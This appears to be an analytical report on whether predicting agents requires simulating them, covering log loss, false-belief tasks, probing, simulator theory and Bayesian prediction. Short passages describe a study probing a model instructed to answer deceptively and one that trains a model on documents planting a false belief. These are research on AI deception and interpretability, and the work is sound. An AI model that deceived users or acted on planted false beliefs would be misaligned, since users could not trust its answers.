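# When does predicting agents well require simulating them?

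## What counts as simulating an agent

Much of modern machine learning trains systems to predict what comes next. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and other systems predict a chess player's next move or the next choice of a volunteer in an experiment. In this report, a predictor is any such system. Predictors very often predict the words or actions of an agent, which is a person, program or fictional character that chooses actions based on beliefs and goals. A predictor that does this well has evidently learnt something about agents, but researchers disagree about how much. It may have memorised turns of phrase or habits of play, inferred a few facts about the agent, or kept track of what the agent believes. Or it may simulate the agent, which in the strict sense means going through the agent's own deliberation step by step to reach its next action.

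If predicting goal-seeking agents well requires running something like their decision-making, then a predictor might contain a goal-seeker, and a language model that portrays a liar might contain the liar's planning. If methods that need less computation work well enough, there is somewhat less reason to worry about either possibility.

### Prediction and its penalty

A predictor gives a probability to each item that could come next, and training scores it by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the item that came next, the penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8 and zero for 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. If item x comes next with true probability q(x), the average penalty is the sum over all x of q(x) · log₂(1/p(x)), which is smallest when the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones. Even then, some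 penalty remains if the outcome is uncertain, such as one bit per toss for a fair coin.

The score depends only on the probabilities, so two systems that give the same probabilities score the same, however differently they compute them. Rare mistakes also have little effect on the average score. A predictor that gives 1 percent to a word that should have had 99 percent loses about 6.6 bits on that word, but if this happens in only one story in a thousand, the average loss is under 0.007 bits per story. Training then only weakly favors whatever computation the rare story needs.

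Most current language models are transformers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the system first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that an earlier "baseball" can settle which sort of "bat" the writer meant, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a channel that all the components share. A final step turns the last vector into probabilities for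 the next token.

Training a transformer to minimize log loss does not settle what it computes to make its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing sums is not thinking about either. The essay also cites research at Anthropic, which found that the company's model Claude predicts line breaks by representing positions along the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotating those curves to compare them. That method would be hard to guess from the training task. The task does not rule out rich internal computation, but it does not guarantee it either. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure.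 Log loss specifies only the problem, so it leaves open whether the procedure involves simulation.

### Four levels of modelling

A story from developmental psychology helps in comparing the possible procedures. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the text continues: "Sally will look for her marble in the". The right next word is "basket", because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and children usually begin to pass it at about four.

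At the lowest level, a predictor has only surface statistics. It might complete the sentence with whichever container follows the words "Sally put". Researchers call such a rule a shallow heuristic. It gives the right answer here and in many retellings with other names and objects, though nothing in it represents Sally's beliefs. Suppose the opening stays the same, but Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble. The rule now fails because it still gives the basket, when Sally will go to the box.

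A better predictor also infers lasting traits. It might estimate a chess player's rating from a game record, or infer that Sally is scatterbrained from earlier pages in which she keeps losing things, and so spread its probability over several containers. Such a trait is a latent variable, a quantity that shaped the text without appearing in it. But because the trait is lasting, Sally is equally scatterbrained in the versions of the story with and without the window, so a predictor that adds only traits to its surface rules has no reason to answer differently.

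To get both tellings right, the predictor needs a record of where Sally believes the marble is, separate from where it actually is. This record updates when she sees or hears something and stays the same while she is out of the room. The predictor also needs a record of what she wants, and a rule that connects her beliefs and wants to her actions, for instance that people look for a thing where they believe it is. These are enough to handle versions of the story in which Sally sees through a window, or a friend tells her what happened or lies to her.

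It runs out when Sally has to work something out. Suppose she has the marble back and wants to hide it from Anne. Anne searches the basket every evening, the box has lost its lid, and the drawer shuts. The rule about where people look is no help. A predictor at the fourth level takes Sally's beliefs and her goal, goes through the hiding places as she would, discards the ones that fail and arrives at the drawer. This is simulation in the strict sense. (Simulator theory, an account of language models as systems that portray characters, uses the word more loosely.)

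Changed stories are still an imprecise test. A predictor might give the right answer, "drawer", because children in other stories hide things in drawers. A wrong answer can mislead too. In one well-known alteration, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made a container transparent, so that its false label could no longer fool anyone. A language model that gets this version wrong may have no trouble with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann cite later work that traced many such errors to a failure to infer that people can see into transparent bags. A language model can lack that knowledge about the world and still represent the character correctly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that deliberately tricky items can end up measuring general reasoning.

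### Encoded, used, computed alike

Researchers can also examine the network's internals. Three claims are often conflated here: that the network encodes information about the agent, that it uses this information, and that it computes the way the agent does. They differ in strength, and each needs its own test.

Researchers test for encoding with a probe. They collect thousands of stories, label each with the place where Sally believes the marble to be, record the residual stream at the last word, and train a small classifier to recover the label from the recorded vector. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the vector contains the information. The classifier has to be simple, usually little more than a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The words of the story already determine what Sally believes, and the activations (the numbers inside the running network) follow from the words,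 so a powerful classifier could work out the belief from activations that merely preserve the text. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise holds that probing would be trivial without the restriction to simple functions. Even a simple probe can find information that the network does not use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can score highly on properties the network does not need for its task.

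To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as well. One common method takes the average activation over stories in which Sally believes "box", subtracts the average over stories in which she believes "basket", and adds the difference to the residual stream while the network processes a new story. If "box" becomes the likelier word, that direction in the stream influences the answer. Another method deletes the information and measures what the network can no longer do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a good intervention as one that alters one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and has a predicted direction of effect. In Sally's case, the network's prediction about where she will look should change, but its answer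 about where the marble really is should not.

In practice, the components a probe relies on need not be the ones that drive a model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in one mid-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of recurring components, called features, and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's answer. Only two features were in the top sixteen on both lists. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the team ranked features on half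 the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between features that ranked high on both counts and those that ranked high only for the probe shrank to about 12 percent against 8.5. The effect is moderate and was measured in only one model.

A successful intervention doesn't show what procedure the network uses. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and they advise treating this kind of steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. A network could represent Sally's belief and use it to predict her action through a process quite unlike hers.

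Hu and colleagues use a robot to illustrate the difference between matching behaviour and matching computation. Animals and children who touch a red dot on their own forehead after seeing it in a mirror supposedly recognise themselves. But an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself. To rule out a similar shortcut in a network, researchers try to reverse-engineer it. They write down a candidate algorithm, with variables such as "Sally's belief" and "options left", and guess which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. Then they run the network on two stories and copy one of those parts from the second run into the first. They swap the same variable in the algorithm, and the network should give the same answer as the algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language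 Models* (2024) describes the share of swaps on which the two agree as a measure of how faithfully the algorithm describes the network. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm is what *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls an abstraction of the network, meaning that the two have the same counterfactual behaviour.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the correspondence between their parts can be arbitrarily complicated. With flexible correspondences, its experiments reached over 80 percent agreement in untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear correspondences avoids this problem, but requires assuming that the network stores its variables linearly. A claim that a predictor computes as Sally does therefore means little until someone says what kind of correspondence they allowed.

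Behaviour on unfamiliar cases is therefore still useful evidence even after a researcher has looked inside the predictor. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms in edge cases and patterns of breakdown. If a predictor goes through the hiding places as Sally does, it should make mistakes where she does, such as when there are too many places to keep in mind. A predictor that relies on similar stories should make mistakes when the wording is strange, even if the choice is easy.

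### Theorists and simulators

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about how people predict one another. The received view, called theory-theory, was that people use a tacit theory of minds, much as speakers are supposed to judge grammar by rules they cannot state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives as a sample law that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman in 1989, instead proposed simulation theory, in which people use their own minds as a model. I imagine having your beliefs and desires, run my own decision-making on them "off-line" so that I do not actually do anything, and ascribe the resulting decision to you. The two methods are like predicting how an aeroplane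 will behave in bad weather by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model aeroplane and trying it.

A child who passes Sally's false-belief task may be applying a law about belief or imagining not having seen the object moved, and passing doesn't show which. The same is true of a language model that answers "basket". Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, notes that psychologists adopted false-belief tasks so that children couldn't pass by simply projecting their own knowledge onto everyone else.

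Daniel Dennett doubted that simulating someone differs from applying a theory of them. He argued that if I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine happening depends on what I know of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be you should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that I am a good deal like you, unlike the bridge, so I can let a similar process run in me without having a theory of it. Davies raised a subtler problem for the distinction. A mechanism whose steps match the steps of a proof in some psychological theory might itself count as tacit knowledge of that theory. His solution is to distinguish theorizing from simulating by what the intermediate states are about. A theorist's states are about beliefs ("Sally believes the marble is in the basket"), whereas a simulator's are about marbles ("the marble is in the basket", held in pretence). One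 could at least look for this sort of difference inside a network.

A trained predictor could likewise either store generalisations about agents or run a decision procedure on an agent's beliefs and goals. But one argument that people simulate others applies less easily to it. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a system would develop a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. People can do this because they already have a planning system for their own actions. A network that has only ever learnt to predict has no actions of its own to plan, so it has no such system to reuse. Training must build the decision procedure, and will tend to do so only where that lowers the loss. There may be partial exceptions, since circuitry that does the sums in a textbook could also be used to predict what Sally will get when she counts her change.

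Some simulation theorists, including Susan Hurley, define simulation as the reuse of one's own mechanism, which would exclude most predictors almost by stipulation. Heal imagined a mind with two decision mechanisms that work on the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. She thought using the second should still count as simulating, and a trained predictor most closely resembles this case. Simulation in the strict sense requires the predictor's steps to correspond to the agent's, regardless of whose mechanism carries them out.

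A predictor can also combine simulation with theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that people do both, though nobody has established how much they do of each. On Heal's account, we simulate rational transitions, such as the one from wanting sushi and knowing who delivers it to picking up the phone, and use theory to predict things like the effects of a drug. A predictor might similarly work through Sally's reasoning about hiding places, but use a stored generalisation to predict what she does after two nights without sleep.

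## The argument that predicting text means simulating its authors

People's beliefs and aims shape what they write. Since 2022, several writers have developed the idea that a system must therefore reproduce the thinking behind people's text to predict it well. Their arguments support different conclusions, and one of the best-known arguments counts against simulation in the strict sense.

### A rule that carries characters

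Simulator theory comes from *Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the name janus. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, a program draws one token from them and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Janus compares the model to a law of physics, which determines how each state of the world leads to the next. The law applies equally to rocks and to people with goals, but has no goals itself. On this view, the model likewise supplies a rule for continuing text, and any goals belong to the characters in the text. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra.

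The comparison explains behaviour that would be odd in a single agent, such as writing both sides of a quarrel, or letting a villain fail when such stories usually end that way. Janus traces this to the training objective. Log loss rewards a model for matching whatever the author wrote, including mistakes and details that hardly anyone plans, such as the year in a timestamp. It also scores each prediction against text that already exists, so steering events doesn't improve the model's score in training. Janus concludes that a pure predictor can portray agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the limit of its own ability.

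Janus also claims that if the loss kept falling during training, the model would have to learn every pattern that helps to predict text, including common-sense reasoning and planning. Janus allows that this might fail, either because some patterns are too hard to learn or because the text contains too little information about what produced it.

### Inferring the author

A law of physics needs a starting state, and a few lines of text reveal little about the person who wrote them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes how a predictor infers the missing information. Each author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes. The training data contain only the writing, but the same beliefs and desires shape the whole document, so its opening carries information about the rest. Someone who has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are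 sentient is that" probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a good predictor must allow for them even though few authors share them. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then causally affect the words the models predict.

In a toy experiment, Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each a list of ten propositions. About a third came from authors who believed the propositions in a set A, a third from authors who believed a different set B, and a third from authors who believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. No article named its author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on these articles. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type in new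 articles with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type articles 89 percent of the time.

That 98 percent may be close to the best possible score. Suppose A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. An author who believes both sets has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from only one of them, and would then look like an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so even an ideal guesser would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. The network had apparently learnt nearly everything it could about the authors from its data. But these authors do not deliberate, because each proposition is a random draw given the author's type. The network therefore only had to infer a lasting trait, and the experiment could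 not have shown simulation in the strict sense.

Andreas's examples from natural text have a similar limit. They suggest that models infer what sort of author wrote the text they are continuing, but they don't require a model to work out what to write in the way that author would. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy. Holding the unit at an extreme value made the generated reviews favourable or unfavourable. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions whose most common answer online is false. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent. Andreas doubts that a single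 pass through a network could, in general, work out what to write as an author would, because planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as a problem requires, while a network of fixed depth performs a fixed number of steps per token.

### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes 8,633 first. A predictor that sees 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. With much longer numbers, multiplying the primes is still easy, but factoring their product is far harder.

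Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers writing the results section of a paper can look up what happened in the laboratory, but a predictor has to infer it. A songwriter may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model has to predict with a few hundred serial steps per token. People also make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to anticipate which ones they will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to portray their errors without having to be error-prone herself.

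These examples show that running the author's procedure is sometimes not enough. Running the prime-picker's procedure again produces a new pair of primes, almost certainly the wrong one. A predictor could repeat the procedure until some pair multiplied to 8,633, but it would be quicker to divide 8,633 by small primes in turn, which the author never did. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would be surprising if a system trained on this task ended up thinking like a person.

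Some readers objected that this infers too much about the trained network from its training task. The examples show that the task is prediction, but leave open whether the network performs it by simulating. Others questioned the claim that the task is harder than being a human, because it compares two tasks without specifying how well either must be done. Predicting text slightly better than chance is easy, and a human brain could always predict its own sensory input better than it does. Neither objection refutes the weaker claim that log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a predictor reaches human ability. The improvement could come from simulating authors more faithfully, or from anything else that makes predictions more accurate.

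### Simulation in the text or in the network

The claim that a language model simulates people can therefore mean two things. On the modest reading, sampling tokens one after another produces a simulation made of text. The text so far is the simulation's state, and the model is the rule that updates it. On the strong reading, the network itself chooses each token by simulating the author, in the strict sense.

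The comparison with physics supports only the modest reading. A table of how often each word follows another is also a rule for continuing text, and drawing from it repeatedly produces a simulation of writing, though a very poor one. Janus later described most of the essay's content as obvious and uncontroversial, which fits this reading. Andreas's argument is more specific about the inside of the network, since it requires internal variables for the author's state, but it doesn't specify how the network uses those variables to predict the next word.

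The best case for the strong reading comes from text that records the outcome of deliberation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that training a model to predict the next move in a chess game favours computation about later moves. If the player chose a move by looking ahead, and no surface feature of the position reveals it, the predictor has to compute the same move somehow. It might examine the same continuations as the player, or recognise a type of position in which that move tends to work.

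Nardo argues in *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* that if any machine that does one task can help do another with little extra work, and vice versa, then it is meaningless to ask which of the two a machine is "really" doing. By this test, predicting tokens and simulating agents might be the same task. Anyone with accurate next-token probabilities can sample from them to get text like the agents' own. The reverse is less straightforward, because someone who can only run simulated authors has to estimate probabilities by counting outcomes, and accurately estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand word takes many thousands of runs.

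One reader replied to Nardo that most such reductions are only partial, and gave the example of Godot, software for making video games. Godot reproduces how light looks in ordinary scenes using shortcuts that don't match anything in the physics. Treating it as a simulation of light works well until a scene contains strange reflective or translucent materials. So Nardo's criterion is a reasonable test of the modest reading, which concerns only the network's output. Andreas's two claims concern what the network encodes and uses, and the strong reading also requires the network to compute as the author does.

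### Objections to the simulator picture

Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, objects that a predictor does not simulate one particular world. Greenblatt gave a model a news opening in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned about a 90 percent probability to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when. Its next-word probabilities therefore have to average over everyone who might have written the opening. A defender of the simulator view replied that "simulation" had always referred to a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt accepted this as the right interpretation of janus, but thought it an unusual use of the word.

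The strong reading is less plausible when many different authors could have written the text. If there are a thousand candidates, running each one's deliberation would take a thousand times as much computation as running one. A predictor would do better to compute what the candidates have in common, or to run in detail only the few whose choices differ. Simulation is therefore most plausible when the text already narrows down the agent and the situation, as the record of a chess game does.

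Greenblatt also shows that good prediction does not guarantee a good simulation, even in the modest sense. The example is a language model with an added token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a probability of 1 percent at every step and can do anything at all once it has appeared. This change raises the model's loss on real text by only about 0.015 bits per token. But if the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the new token appears is over 99.99 percent, and the text after it need not resemble anything a person would write. A perfect predictor could not behave like this, but every actual model is imperfect.

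Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that calling a model a simulator adds much to saying that it predicts which token would come next in its training data. The plainer description sometimes also predicts the model's behavior better. Armstrong (2023), in *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, had a model write reviews of non-existent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of such a character should admit to not knowing the film, but the model wrote the reviews, presumably because reviews usually follow review headings in its training data.

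Lawrence Chan replied to Barnes that the simulator picture adds the fact that the data come from many different agents, so the context should determine which kind of behaviour appears. The picture also corrects the view that a language model is one agent with one goal, or that it merely repeats phrases. Neither point is evidence that the network simulates anyone in the strict sense.

Another objection is that a predictor needs to model an author in detail only where the detail changes the next word. Traditional weather forecasts, for comparison, divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learnt regularities from past weather and forecasts with far less computation, though a changing climate might make those regularities less reliable. Much of what people write may also be predictable from learnt regularities. Log loss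 gives rare items little weight, so training barely rewards working through a plan that decides only an occasional word. The argument is weaker for data such as game records, where a large share of the items are hard decisions.

Claims about perfect prediction are also a poor guide to the models people build. Greenblatt expects the world to have changed radically before anyone builds a nearly perfect predictor of internet text. Barnes adds that for most prompts there is no fact about what perfect prediction would be. If asked for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, a model might correctly predict the numbers someone would have made up, since invented results are more likely than real ones to appear in its data. Yudkowsky's argument partly avoids this objection, because it depends only on the direction in which training pushes a model. But training to lower the loss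 favours simulation only if simulation is the easiest improvement available to that network.

### Where the strong reading and heuristics differ

An experiment can separate the two views if it changes what an agent should do while leaving the text nearly the same. For example, suppose a story says that Sally hides her marble in the drawer because Anne searches the basket every evening, and the experimenter changes one sentence to say that Sally wants Anne to find it. A predictor that simulates Sally's reasoning should switch its prediction to the basket, even if it has never read such a story. A predictor that relies on stories about hiding things should tend to keep predicting the drawer. A single switch could still come from a stored rule about helpful characters, so the test needs many combinations of goals and obstacles that are absent from the training data.

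The number of steps in the agent's reasoning should matter too. A test could lengthen Sally's problem from two steps to four to eight while keeping the wording equally familiar. A network that follows her reasoning should do well until the steps no longer fit into one pass, whereas a heuristic's success should depend mainly on how familiar the wording is. The test is harder to interpret if the model can write out its reasoning before answering, because the deliberation can then take place in the text, which even the modest reading allows.

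It also matters whether a prediction relies on the agent's beliefs or on everything the network has learnt. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested this on the assistant character of an open language model. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a false belief, for instance about which molecules an enzyme needs, and that the belief is false. A predictor of Qwen3 should repeat the error when its instructions call it Qwen3 and give the truth when they call it Claude. A system that acts on all its knowledge should give the truth under both names. The trained model made harmless errors more often as Qwen3, but it largely avoided errors that could hurt a user. When the documents were only in the prompt, it did not adopt the false belief at all. The researchers judged the result mostly negative for the view that the model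 predicts its persona. Even the positive part is ambiguous, because the model may have taken the name as an instruction to play a part.

The most distinctive sign of simulation inside the network would be representations of the options that the agent considers and rejects. A heuristic can predict the drawer directly from the situation, but a predictor that works through Sally's choice should represent the basket and the box as candidates before it rejects them. If researchers then alter the internal variable that marks the drawer as usable, the network should select from the remaining candidates.

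## What mathematics says accurate prediction requires

Probability theory defines the best possible prediction of an agent's next action, regardless of what system makes it. This ideal determines which facts about the agent a predictor needs and which it can ignore. Recent theorems about competent agents extend this reasoning to the world the agent acts in.

### The ideal predictor of an unknown agent

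Suppose a predictor knows what kinds of agent exist and how common each kind is, but not which kind it is watching. A kind g is a goal together with a set of beliefs. If h is the history so far and a is a possible next action, the best probability for a is

P(a | h) = Σ P(g | h) · P(a | g, h),

where the sum runs over all kinds g. The factor P(g | h) is the posterior, the probability that the agent is of kind g in view of everything it has done. To compute it, start with how common the kind is, multiply by the probability that such an agent would have taken each action in the history, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The factor P(a | g, h) is the probability that an agent of kind g would now do a. The ideal prediction is therefore a weighted average of what each possible agent would do.

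Suppose a story leaves it unclear whether Sally was looking through the window when Anne moved the marble, and the predictor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she was. If Sally goes to the box 95 percent of the time when she looked and 5 percent of the time when she didn't, the predictor should give "box" a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A predictor that assumed Sally looked and gave "box" 95 percent would have an average log loss of 1.43 bits, compared with 0.90 for the weighted average.

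Like log loss, the formula doesn't specify a procedure for making predictions. A predictor could run every candidate agent and average their choices, but it could also take P(a | g, h) from a table or a rule of thumb, or arrive at the total without computing any of its terms.

### What knowing the goal is worth

The ideal predictor's average penalty equals the entropy of the next action, written H(A | history), which measures how uncertain the action remains given the history. If someone told the predictor the agent's goal G, the average penalty would fall to H(A | history, G). The saving is

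I(A; G | history) = H(A | history) − H(A | history, G).

This quantity is the mutual information between the action and the goal. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) define mutual information as how much fixing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average.

A real predictor has to infer an agent's goal from its past actions. If those actions affect the next one only through the agent's goal and present situation, then using them can improve prediction by at most I(A; G | situation) bits per action, the same improvement as being given the goal. This limit is zero in situations where every goal leads to the same action. For example, if diners open the menu first whether they want fish or soup, knowing which they want doesn't help predict that first action, so training to predict it doesn't favor representing the goal at that point.

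### A corridor and a maze

Suppose an agent is in a long corridor, and its goal is equally likely to be at the left end or the right end. At each step it moves towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. Before the agent moves, a predictor that doesn't know the goal gives each direction a probability of 1/2, so the next step has an uncertainty of one bit. If the first step goes right, the probability that the goal is on the right rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next step also goes right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits. Watching more steps lowers it further on average, but never below 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of a 90-to-10 choice, which remains even when the predictor is sure of the goal. Knowing the goal from the start would reduce the uncertainty by 0.53 bits per step, and watching a single step reduces it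 by 0.32 bits for the next one.

Each step right multiplies the odds of a right-hand goal by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each step left divides them by 9. The posterior therefore depends only on the number of right steps minus the number of left steps. For example, twelve steps right and ten left give the predictor the same posterior as two steps right.

| Right steps minus left steps | Probability that the goal is on the right | Probability that the next step is right | Uncertainty of the next step |
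|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.50 bits |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.47 bits |

A counter and a fixed rule that turns the count into a probability are therefore enough for ideal prediction. The count contains all the information in the history about the agent's goal. A probe would find the count, and changing it would change the predictions. But no part of the counter corresponds to an agent choosing where to step. Predicting this way involves inferring a lasting trait, which is only the second of the four levels of modelling.

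Now suppose the agent is in a maze whose walls change every episode. Its goal is either A or B, and the predictor can see where both are. The agent takes the next step on the shortest route to its goal with probability 0.9. Counting right and left steps no longer works, because the way to a goal on the left may lead through a gap in the wall on the right. To update the posterior, the predictor needs to know which steps lie on the shortest route to each goal, and because the walls are new, it has to compute those routes.

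One method starts at A and labels each neighbouring square 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every square has a number. A step towards A then leads to a smaller number. The predictor numbers the squares from B in the same way. The odds shift towards A when the agent takes a step that fits A but not B, and don't change when a step fits both equally well.

This is much more than a shallow heuristic, since the predictor works out a plan for each goal. Whether it is simulation in the strict sense depends on how the agent finds its way. The agent may search forwards from where it stands, trying passages and backing out of dead ends, while the predictor works backwards from the goals. The predictor would then get every route right without simulating the agent in the strict sense, because its steps would not correspond to the agent's.

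Even here, inferring the goal can improve prediction only slightly. If the shortest routes to A and B leave through the same door, knowing the goal doesn't help until the agent has gone through it. At a two-way fork where the routes separate, knowing the goal reduces prediction loss by at most 0.53 bits. If one step in ten is such a fork, a predictor that never tried to infer the goal would lose at most about 0.05 bits per step.

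### What a predictor has to remember

The count in the corridor is a simple way of storing a belief state, the probability distribution over a hidden process's possible states given everything observed so far. (The belief is the predictor's. The hidden state may include beliefs of the agent's own, such as where Sally thinks the marble is.) Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it. Let η be the list of probabilities of the hidden states, and let T(x) be a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing the symbol x. After seeing x, the new belief state is

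η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the corridor the hidden state is the goal, which never changes, so the rule reduces to multiplying or dividing the odds by nine.

Shalizi and Crutchfield sorted histories into groups, called causal states, to find out how much of the past a predictor needs. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. They proved that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire history, and that any other summary of the past that predicts equally well must differ between histories in different causal states, ignoring histories with probability zero. In this sense, the causal state is the least that a perfect predictor can remember. In the corridor, the finite histories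 have one causal state for each value of the count.

The proof covers futures of every length, but training usually scores a language model only on the next token. Shai and colleagues use a simple process to illustrate why this difference matters less than it seems. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and the predictor starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only because the predictor can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. The two histories give the same probabilities for the next digit, but the predictor must still distinguish them to predict the digit after that. If the next digit is 0, then "010" must continue with 0 and "100" with 1, and a predictor that had merged the histories would have to guess.

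This argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which read each token once and carry a summary forward. Because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the requirement applies to transformers too. Their experiments on small transformers supported this hypothesis. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the probabilities of the process never change and that the predictor knows them exactly. They leave open how much accuracy a predictor must lose if it has less memory than the causal states require.

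Predicting an agent can take more memory than the agent itself uses. The agent in the corridor has to remember only one bit, its goal, while the ideal predictor needs a count with no upper limit. Shai and colleagues note that generating data usually takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting it. As with the author who multiplied two primes, copying the agent's procedure is not enough, because the agent doesn't keep the count that the predictor needs.

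### What competent behaviour reveals about the world

The predictor in the maze needed a map as well as a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learnt how its environment works. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent's policy is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

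A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The agent need not be perfect. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability q, an agent with failure rate δ achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)q. The main theorem holds for any agent that meets this standard on all goals with up to n sub-goals. Its policy alone then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

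√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof describes how to extract the estimate from an agent's choices, even if the agent never states a probability. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with an unknown probability P, and the robot has a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then open the door at most k times in 100 tries, or press a red button and then open it more than k times in 100 tries. A perfect agent presses the button that goes with the more likely outcome. If k is 100, it presses green, since more than 100 successes are impossible. If k is very low, it presses red unless the door hardly ever opens. The choice switches at the median number of successes, so if 30 is the lowest k for which the robot presses green, P is close to 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch at a k that is too low or too high, but its failure rate limits the size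 of the error.

A goal built from a hundred attempts has 201 sub-goals. If P is 0.3, the error is then at most about 0.046 for a perfect agent, and still only 0.065 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an outcome has a 1 percent chance, the error can be about one percentage point, so an agent could treat that outcome as impossible and still meet the standard.

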